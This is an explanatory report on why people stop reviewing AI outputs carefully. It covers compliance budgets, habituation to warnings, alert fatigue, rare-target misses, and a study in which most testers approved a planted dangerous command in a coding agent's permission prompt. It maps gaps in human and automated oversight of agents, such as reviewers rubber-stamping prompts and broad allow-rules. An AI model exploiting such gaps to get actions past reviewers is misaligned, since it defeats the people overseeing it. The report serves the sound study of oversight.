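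Workarounds can also take a lot of effort. One employee carried two company laptops because neither allowed everything the job required. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse suggest that such a burden quickly exhausts the compliance budget, and that the employee may end up travelling with only the less restricted laptop.

A rule can be failing even when nobody complains about it. Eight of the employees said that when they reported security concerns, nothing seemed to happen. Employees who expect no response may find their own solution and say nothing, while the security department assumes that everyone is following the official one.

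### Developers who settle for good enough

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 behaved in much the same way. The Microsoft researchers concluded that developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight of coding agents. One way to do this was to rely on passing tests. One developer said that reading test results and asking the agent to fix the failures was easier than going through the code. Another argued that nobody would have to read the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they covered everything the product needed.

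Other developers skimmed the agent's explanation of its changes, or had it draw a diagram of how data moved through the program. When the code used a library they didn't know, some trusted the agent. One developer often gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if their answers were similar. Comparing the answers could reveal a mistake made by one agent, but not a mistake made by both.

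The developers also moved some of the effort to an earlier stage. They wrote detailed specifications, listed things the agent must never delete, and split projects into small tasks whose results were easier to check. Few watched the agent while it worked. One had started writing specifications because watching and criticising every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Counting only the minutes spent on the finished code would leave out this earlier work.

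Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness, and explain them through *bounded rationality*, the idea that people with limited time and knowledge look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Bounded rationality and a compliance budget both predict that developers will skim. But if there is a budget, a developer should also skim more after a morning of other required checks than on a quiet day, even when the code is the same. The interviews can't show whether that happens, because the researchers didn't compare the same developer under light and heavy loads.

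Most of the developers worked at companies with plenty of resources, and they generally gave their agents small tasks. The researchers expect less experienced people to have more trouble. Longer tasks would also make the final review harder.

### Expert reviewers with more to read

Developers who use agents can at least decide how much work to generate, but in many organisations one person generates a document and sends it to another to check. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, 2026) describes employees who use AI to produce reports and presentations on subjects they know little about. An expert then has to correct the errors, remove invented facts and take responsibility for the result. A 50-page report may take 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to review.

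Tate and Yang say that the person who drafted a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. This can happen even if each review takes no longer than before. If a report that once took 40 hours to write now takes two and a half to generate, and review still takes ten, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 80%. But the same person can now generate 16 reports in the time it used to take to write one, and those would need 160 hours of review.

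Some reviewers cope by letting problems through. Experts in the organisations that Tate and Yang spoke to burned out, and many left. Tate and Yang worry that less experienced colleagues may replace these experts, trust AI-generated material more, and sign it off faster. The backlog would then shrink, which could look like an improvement to managers. This problem would differ from an exhausted budget, because a junior reviewer with plenty of time may still not know enough to see what is wrong.

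The article is a comment piece that draws on an industry panel for business students. It doesn't give the number of people or organisations involved, and the part about junior replacements is a warning about what may happen. Reid and colleagues call the wider problem "oversight saturation", in which AI agents produce more than people can review. They point out that it can exist long before a failure reveals it.

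### Trivial checks, unrelated chores and workarounds

Suppose that an insurance employee is willing to spend an hour a day on required checks and similar duties. The figures here are invented.

| Demand | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| 40 routine approvals of AI outputs | 40 |
| Logins and password changes | 10 |
| A form for recording working time | 10 |
| Two high-risk AI drafts | 30 |
| Total | 90 |

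The checks take 90 minutes in total, but the employee will give them only an hour. If the high-risk drafts arrive last, the employee will have already used up the hour and may sign them unread. Dropping 30 of the 40 routine approvals would leave enough time for the high-risk drafts and the remaining 10 approvals.

An employee with an hour for review who knew which drafts were risky could read those first and rubber-stamp the rest, and the routine approvals would do little harm. Trivial checks are most likely to crowd out important ones when the reviewer can't tell them apart before opening them, or when the software won't continue until someone has answered each prompt. Claude Code's permission prompts have both problems. Labelling items by risk might therefore help even without reducing their number, if the labels are accurate.

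The table also includes duties unrelated to AI. If all required effort draws on one budget, a slower login system could make people review AI outputs less carefully, and the team that runs the review step might never learn the cause. That team could also improve reviewing by persuading another department to drop a form. The employees who spoke to Kirlappos and colleagues were frustrated by several kinds of security task. This gives some support to the idea that burdens combine within security, but we can only guess whether timesheets and expense claims count too.

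Workarounds can show managers where a prescribed check doesn't fit the work. If developers read the tests instead of the code, their company could improve the tests and have someone review them carefully. If doctors search a draft note only for drug names, the reason may be that reading the whole note takes too long. The hospital should find out which errors the doctors are looking for and what the search misses before deciding whether to adopt their method, because searching for drug names would not reveal a symptom that the draft left out.

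Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise as an agent's work becomes more complex. Either could mean that reviewers have reached their limit. Review times also fall when people become more skilled or the outputs become easier to read, so an organisation would need to compare similar outputs on busy and quiet days, and to know how many errors reviewers were catching.

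### Has anyone found the budget?

None of these studies estimated the size of a compliance budget, such as how many minutes an employee would give, or how much of it one unpleasant task used up. Sasse's slides mention laboratory work on perceived effort with a modified version of NASA's workload questionnaire, but a score for how demanding a task feels does not show when someone will stop complying.

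Without a measurement of the budget, the model can explain almost any behavior after the fact. If employees follow a rule, they must have had budget left, and if they ignore it, they must have run out. To test the model, a researcher would have to estimate the limit beforehand and use it to predict which checks people will skip.

The later studies are much larger than the first, but they mostly support one half of the model. The 126 interviews and 1,256 survey responses are good evidence that employees break rules that interfere with their work. But the file-sharing scenario presents a single conflict with a single deadline, so Herley's reasoning about individual checks would explain the answers just as well as a budget used up by other tasks. The interviews provide some evidence that burdens accumulate, since some employees complained about the number of passwords or about security in general.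 The same small group of researchers did most of this work, and some of the publications use overlapping interviews, so they aren't independent confirmations. The employees in the 2014 study were also volunteers describing their own behaviour, though a promise of anonymity may have made them more honest.

An experiment could test directly whether required effort adds up. Researchers could give every reviewer the same ten important outputs, some with planted errors, and randomly assign some reviewers an extra hundred trivial approvals. If those reviewers spent less time on the important outputs and caught fewer errors, that would show the trivial approvals did harm. To separate a shared budget from boredom with approvals, a third group could do an unrelated chore that took equally long. If that group also did worse, boredom with approvals would not fully explain the effect.

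The compliance budget also resembles *ego depletion*, the psychological theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that people use up by exerting it. Large attempts to reproduce the theory's main experiments have found little or no effect, but the compliance budget does not depend on that theory. Beautement and colleagues described employees weighing the burdens of compliance against its benefits, and even a fully rested employee can decide that the day's required checks take more time than the job allows.

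Reviewers also get tired, which calls for different remedies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks and sharing long periods of oversight among several people. This should help a reviewer who wants to check but can no longer concentrate. A reviewer who has decided that the checks take too much time from other work will probably keep skipping them after a break.

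## Repetition and rarity: why people stop noticing

Reviewers can also stop checking without deciding to. A developer who has approved the same prompt 200 times may mean to read the next one and still press the key before taking in the command, because repetition has weakened their attention. Rarity is a separate problem, because people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it seldom appears. Reviewers of a good AI system face both problems, since many of its outputs look alike and most are fine.

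### How habituation works

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from the 1970s. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it, and they unconsciously compare each later warning with that model. If the two match, they rely on memory and pay less attention to the screen. Their attention returns when the warning looks different, and partly recovers after a period without the warning, as the memory fades.

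A developer who has decided that a prototype isn't worth checking will probably start checking if the code is going to handle customers' money. A habituated developer presses the key before thinking about the stakes, so raising them may do little, but a prompt that looks different might help. The two causes are hard to separate in real behaviour. Vance and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those later said they did so because they saw warnings every day. They may have stopped noticing warnings or concluded from experience that warnings are usually wrong.

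### Five days in a brain scanner

To observe habituation directly, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 16 people from an American university for half an hour a day on five consecutive days. A scanner fault left usable data from 15 of them. The participants looked at pictures of computer screens, including 40 different security warnings that each appeared four times a day. Twenty warnings always looked the same, and the other 20 looked different each time, with an added symbol, a red background, a wobble or a zoom. Participants rated how serious each warning was while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers also showed new pictures of ordinary software every day to distinguish habituation from general tiredness.

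Activity in brain areas that process images fell as the same warnings reappeared. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per picture on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. Participants also habituated to the changing warnings, but more slowly. With each repetition within a day, the number of points they looked at fell by about a third less than for the fixed warnings. Changing the appearance did not improve the overnight recovery.

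A wish to save time can't easily explain these results, because every picture stayed on the screen for three seconds whether or not anyone looked at it. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on the experiment, concluded that the root cause of habituation is an automatic brain response, not wilful carelessness. But a fixed warning contained nothing new the second time, and someone who recognises a warning can look at it less and still respond correctly. The scanner experiment didn't test whether people obeyed the warnings.

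### Three weeks of permission warnings

In the second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and asked students to install and rank three of its apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these permissions before starting. To make the risk seem real, the researchers pretended to have no connection with the store.

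Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part long enough to be included in the results. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 listed a forbidden permission.

| | Fixed design | Changing design |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 55 | 47 |
| Risky apps refused at the start | 87% | 87% |
| Risky apps refused after three weeks | 55% | 76% |

With the fixed design, the share of risky apps that students wrongly installed rose from 13% to 45%, even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day. The students still seemed to know which permissions were dangerous and to care about them. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones. The odds that a student would refuse a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more from the warnings, though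 this estimate is imprecise.

Another possible explanation is what the researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated. That would be a judgement about risk, of the kind Herley described, rather than a failure to notice. Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to the students with the changing design either, yet they still refused 76% of risky apps. This is good evidence that habituation caused much of the 21-point gap between the groups. The comparison doesn't explain why refusals also fell by 11 points among students with the changing design, who may have habituated more slowly, learned to distrust the warnings, or both. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether people would eventually get used to the changes.

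Even in the fixed design, the list of permissions varied from app to app, so the students were overlooking new and important information in a familiar layout. Vance and colleagues cite a more extreme result from an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others. After people had seen a dialog box many times in quick succession, only 14% immediately noticed that its message had changed. A coding agent's permission prompt is similar because each new command appears in the same box.

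### How doctors respond to drug alerts

Software for prescribing drugs interrupts doctors with alerts about allergies, unsuitable doses and dangerous combinations. Doctors can override an alert, which means dismissing it and prescribing the drug anyway. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports about 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Prescribers overrode 95% of them, and for 37.7% they recorded no reason. For inpatients, there were 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

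Researchers usually blame *alert fatigue*, a decline in attention to warnings that are frequent and mostly unimportant. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians get so many uninformative alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to a particular alert the more often they see it, much as in habituation. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

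The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of drug alerts, which left little room for acceptance to fall further.

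Ancker and colleagues found no support for desensitisation. If clinicians became desensitised to individual reminders, they should have accepted a new one most often in its first months. Only one of six new reminders showed that pattern. It was for flu vaccinations, which many patients had probably already had by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and clinicians who already received over 4,000 a year may have been habituated to reminders in general. The paper also cites a study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence on desensitisation is mixed, while overload and repeats have better support. But the Ancker study was observational, so it can't prove that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance.

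Like a high approval rate, a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. A doctor may override a drug alert because the patient has taken the drug safely for years. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. In one intensive care study, doctors overrode 93% of alerts about doses, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 alerts about drugs that could be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of these, but in a sample of 289 overrides, 29.4% were appropriate. That is about 104 inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts in intensive care and 552 per 1,000 for the kidney alerts, over five times as many despite the lower override rate.

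In the kidney study, prescribers who had received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who had received fewer. Alert fatigue could explain the difference, but the 40 prescribers with the most alerts may also have treated different kinds of patients. Only five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at harm to patients, but all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

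Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The share of alerts that pharmacists accepted thus doubled, from 7% to 14%, but this could have happened without them paying any more attention. If pharmacists accept 70 alerts out of 1,000, and the hospital removes 500 that they always overrode, they then accept 70 out of 500, or 14%. Removing useless alerts still saves time. To show that people also notice the remaining alerts more, a hospital would have to compare responses to the same important alerts before and after the change.

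### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

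Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old breast X-rays, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. With these added, about 1% of the X-rays showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half of the X-rays showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to a radiologist who looked carefully enough. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the radiologists knew they were in a study, but the researchers point out that people should, if anything, be more motivated when they believe a real patient's health is at stake.

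One explanation is that people want more evidence before they report something rare. Suppose a shape on an airport scanner is ten times as common in bags with a weapon as in harmless ones. If half of all bags contain a weapon, a bag with that shape has a 91% chance of containing one. If only one bag in 100 does, the chance is 9%. Reporting fewer ambiguous shapes is therefore sensible when weapons are rare, and it reduces false alarms. Evans and colleagues compare this caution to doubting that you have seen a flying saucer. But it can still be the wrong response when a miss could kill someone, even if it reduces the total number of mistakes.

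*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people leaned strongly towards answering that no target was present, but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because journals published the more striking results, so the true shift could be smaller than the average.

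People also stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image and answered "absent" more quickly when targets were rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that in more than a third of the cancers radiologists miss, they never looked at the area around the tumour. Pressing the same key hundreds of times can add to the problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes develop a habit of answering "absent" and may then do so before they have finished looking. A reviewer who nearly always clicks "approve" could develop the same habit.

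A recent experiment suggests that boredom may matter more than researchers had thought. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 people and in half of the displays for the other 33. The researchers periodically asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. It doesn't explain everything, because people whose minds wandered were slower to answer "absent", while people searching for rare targets were generally faster. If the finding holds in real review work, varying the work might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

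Adding reviewers doesn't always solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students labelled images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average. The majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, most of the group will usually miss it. An organisation could instead stop an output whenever any one reviewer objects, which would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

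The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and slowing their responses. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one improved detection, which was inserting short bursts of searches where targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. This also increased false alarms. Planting known errors among AI outputs would be similar.

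### What happens when the AI system gets better

As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so the low-prevalence effect should make reviewers more likely to miss each one. But the share of all outputs that are bad and get past the reviewer is *b*(1 − *c*), where *b* is the base rate and *c* the catch rate, so this share rises only if the miss rate, 1 − *c*, rises by a larger factor than the base rate falls.

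In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, a little over four times, but targets became 50 times rarer, so people missed fewer of them overall. Per 1,000 images, they missed 35 targets when half of the images contained one and three when 1% did. The following invented figures show what might happen with an AI system that goes from 100 errors per 1,000 outputs to ten.

| | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Catch rate | Errors stopped | Errors that get through |
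|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| New system | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| New system without review | 10 | 0% | 0 | 10 |

The reviewers have become much worse at catching errors, but only a quarter as many get through as before. Even with no checking, the new system would let through half as many errors as the old one did with careful review.

If the error rate only halved, to 50 per 1,000, and the catch rate still fell to 50%, 25 errors would get through instead of 20. The laboratory results don't suggest that halving the error rate would lower the catch rate that much by itself, because most of them come from much bigger differences in how often targets appear. But reviewers who hear that the new version "hardly ever makes mistakes" may relax more than the true error rate justifies.

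The organisation could also overestimate how much protection it has. If it measured an 80% catch rate with the old system and assumes the rate still holds, it will expect two errors per 1,000 outputs to get through with the new one, but five will. If it then uses the new system for ten times as much work, 50 errors will get through in the time that 20 used to. Errors may also do more harm if the organisation gives the better system more important tasks.

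Each check is also worth less when errors are rarer. At five minutes per output, a reviewer stops about one error an hour with the old system and about one every 17 hours with the new one.

A falling catch rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers have stopped paying attention, because they may have correctly judged that each output needs less of it. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, the reviewer knows the AI system's error rate, never gets bored, and chooses how long to check by weighing the time against the harm from missed errors. With Lijo's figures, if 10% of drafts are bad, the reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of the bad ones. If only 1% are bad, the reviewer should spend less than a minute on each, which catches 15%. In both cases, about 8.5 bad drafts per 1,000 get through. A better AI system saves this reviewer time but doesn't reduce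 the number of missed errors until it is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

### From warnings and X-rays to long documents

The research on warnings applies most directly to approval prompts, which are short, frequent and nearly identical. Developers may well catch fewer bad commands as a coding session goes on. Long AI outputs are less repetitive. A doctor who reads 20 AI-drafted notes sees 20 different patients' histories, so there is less reason to expect habituation to the text itself. But the notes may share a layout and stock phrases, and the students in the app store experiment overlooked new information when only the layout was familiar. Doctors might similarly start skimming a section that has been correct in every previous note. This inference is plausible, but Vance and colleagues tested nothing longer than a warning.

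In older experiments on attention, people watched for brief signals that they couldn't look at again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people who screen medical images can look at each one until they choose to move on. A reviewer can do the same with an AI-written report, so reviewers and image screeners could both be prone to stopping too soon.

But radiologists know roughly what a tumour looks like, while an error in a report could be a wrong number, an invented source or a missing sentence. To find it, the reviewer may need to know the subject or compare the report with another document. A long document can also contain several errors, and small mistakes may be common enough to keep the reviewer alert even when dangerous ones are rare. In the Melbourne study of AI scribes, doctors made an average of 3.5 additions per note, which regularly reminded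 them that the drafts were incomplete.

Reviewers of AI outputs often don't find out whether their decisions were right, which could make the low-prevalence effect weaker than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "nothing there" in studies that gave people feedback on their answer after every image. With such feedback, people constantly see how rare targets are. Without it, people in some sorting tasks instead begin to count more borderline cases as targets. Reviewers who see few serious errors might likewise start correcting trivial ones, which would keep their correction rate up without making the outputs much safer.

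The closest evidence on long outputs comes from a study by Biro and colleagues of AI-drafted messages to patients. The researchers planted errors in the drafts, and the doctors who reviewed them caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The study doesn't show whether rarity caused the misses. To find out, researchers would have to give similar drafts to two groups of doctors and make errors common for one group and rare for the other. That would take a lot of reading, because if 1% of drafts contained an error, a doctor would have to review about 3,000 drafts to encounter 30 errors.

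## Approval prompts for coding agents: what users do

Coding agents' permission prompts resemble the security warnings that people tune out. Anthropic has counted how often Claude Code users approve these prompts and tested how often people stop a dangerous action when prompted.

### Where the prompts come from

An agent works in small steps. To fix a bug, it may search the project, open several files, edit two of them, install a package, run the tests, and start again when a test fails. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode can read files without approval. It must wait for the developer's answer before most edits, network access and shell commands (typed instructions that run a program).

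Shell commands that only display information run without a prompt. The software recognises them by comparing each command's text with a built-in list and any rules the developer has saved. This comparison can't establish what a command will do, so the software prompts the developer whenever the text leaves doubt about this. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command needs approval if any of its parts fails the check, if the software can't fully parse it, or if it is longer than 10,000 characters. Two steps that are harmless separately can also trigger a prompt together. For example, if the agent moves to another folder and then runs Git, a program that tracks versions of the code, it needs approval because Git may run scripts stored in the new folder.

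Anthropic estimates that approval prompts require each developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A developer who spent 30 seconds on each of 100 prompts would lose 50 minutes. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and then surveyed 115. One interviewee thought the prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

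Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, they found no way to turn approvals off or give them in advance. Users of commercial agents often had to choose between many prompts and an automated reviewer they could hardly inspect or control.

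As with `npm test`, the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks the agent to delete the files left over from the last build and recompile the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which can be safe in one project and destructive in another.

### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review these prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

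The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, and the check blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
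| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the check, which would have stopped 937 commands alone and 943 with their refusals included. They refused about 5% of the 116 commands that the check let through. But they were answering every prompt in the session, and someone who saw only a few doubtful commands might look at them more closely.

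The comparison also depends on how many harmless commands each reviewer blocks, since a check that blocked everything would stop every dangerous command. The experiment gives no such figure for the testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report from earlier in 2026, says the automated check blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions. The 13.6% is the result for a large group of testers, and a careful person might do better. Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards.

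The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he accepted the main conclusion, because asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly would not make them safe. He also pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands.

### How much repetition explains

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked the same share regardless of session length.

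Habituation could explain a fall of that size, but so could tiredness or impatience to finish. A tester may also have reasoned that an agent that had made 50 harmless requests was unlikely to do anything terrible on the 51st. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

It also doesn't establish that the earlier prompts caused the fall. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomly assigned session length or the position of the dangerous command. People who click through prompts quickly may get through more of them, so the group with 50 or more could contain more people who never read prompts. Harder tasks could also have made sessions longer and left testers with less attention for the prompts. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in each group. If only 100 had reached 50 prompts, a rate of 5% would be based on five refusals.

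Even if repetition caused the whole decline, it would account for only a small part of the failure. If all 1,053 testers had refused the command at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143. That is only 36 of the 910 who approved it, so most of them would have approved it near the start of a session too.

The students in Vance and colleagues' app store did much better than Anthropic's testers, still refusing 55% of risky apps after seeing the same warning for three weeks. But the students knew exactly which permissions to refuse, while the testers hadn't been told to look for anything. Forbidden permissions were also common in the app warnings, whereas each tester saw only one planted command per session. That rarity probably lowered the catch rate, but it can hardly explain the result alone, since the testers missed 86% of the commands and people missed only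 30% of the rare targets in Wolfe's baggage images.

Some testers may already have been habituated to approval prompts when the session began. Anyone who had used coding agents for months would have answered thousands of them. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Months of repetition could therefore matter much more than an afternoon of it. Comparing newcomers with experienced users would help to settle this, but Anthropic doesn't report such a comparison.

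### Little to lose

The testers had almost no personal reason to refuse a command. If one wiped the test environment, they would lose nothing of their own, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Reading each prompt would only have slowed the coding they thought they were there to do. By Herley's reasoning, many of them were sensible to approve without reading. Developers on a real project have more to lose, so their catch rate may well be higher.

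Many developers say they check more carefully when the risk is greater. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 30.8% said they take more care at work than on personal projects. Deadlines can have the opposite effect. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything at all.

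A larger survey makes it doubtful that high stakes are enough to make developers review closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. For six of the seven types, the 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing so more often than the others. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge.

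Knowing about an incident presumably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who tick more boxes throughout a questionnaire would also produce a similar pattern. The two surveys are compatible, because the same developer may look at a deletion more closely than at a test run and still look at both less closely than a colleague who does less dangerous work. Wu and colleagues' results don't support the idea that warning developers about the danger will make them read the prompts.

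### Commands that people can't judge

A tester can also read a dangerous command without recognising the danger. Someone might mistake `git reset --hard` for routine housekeeping if they don't know that it discards changes that haven't been saved to the project's history. Anthropic calls the planted commands "clearly dangerous" but gives no examples, so it is hard to judge how clear the danger would have been to the testers. It also describes the testers as "professional testers" in the article but as "paid developers" in a chart caption. Professional testers may know much less about shell commands than developers do.

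Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether they understand what they approve. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behave, but some interviewees could judge only the results they saw, and one had approved an action and then watched the agent do something unexpected. Of those asked about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Anthropic's testers were different people, but if 47.7% of them had read the prompt carefully and understood it, far more would have refused than the 13.6% who did.

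*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with simpler prompts and a very different catch rate. People without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain words and named the data, recipient or amount. People refused 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per action.

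That experiment had no real stakes either, since the accounts and money were imaginary, so low stakes don't always lead people to approve nearly everything. But the two experiments differ in several ways. Yan's participants saw few prompts, and they had reason to refuse more than a third of them. They didn't need to know any commands, and their only task was to supervise the agent, whereas Anthropic's testers had code to write. Whether to allow the unrequested actions was also partly a matter of taste. While 88% of the group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, only 21% let it announce the trip in public. The difference between 59.6% and 13.6% doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

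Anthropic's result is best understood as a low catch rate with several causes that the study's design can't separate. The sample is large enough that chance would shift the 13.6% catch rate by only about two percentage points. The study can't show how the same people would behave with their own files at risk. Each person also saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that about one tester in seven always reads the prompts, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven.

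### Careful with code, careless with actions

If developers have a compliance budget, a limit on the effort they will put into checks, those who review code carefully might review approval prompts less closely. In a rough test of this using Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

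Careful code reviewers didn't neglect the prompts more than other people did, but they weren't reliably better either. If effort spent on code simply left less for the prompts, they would have neglected them more. But comparing different people is a weak test of that trade-off, because conscientious developers may put more effort into everything. The same developer might still neglect the prompts on a day with a lot of code to read.

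Wu and colleagues conclude that reviewing code and approving actions are separate checks. An action can do harm that never appears in the code, as when an agent reads a file of passwords without changing the program. The share of developers who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. However, developers who inspected code changes line by line approved four of the riskier types of action less casually. This habit may give them something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely to have it.

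### Approving nearly everything, or switching the prompts off

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. The engineering report from earlier in the year put the figure at 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3% within months. Users may have grown less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer things worth refusing. The experiment is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure, because most prompts in ordinary use concern safe, routine commands, while everyone in the experiment faced a command they should have refused.

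The approval rate also excludes commands covered by a saved *allow-rule*, which run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had themselves written at least one such rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. An agent can use Python to delete files or start other programs, so in practice a rule allowing Python permits nearly as much as a rule allowing every command.

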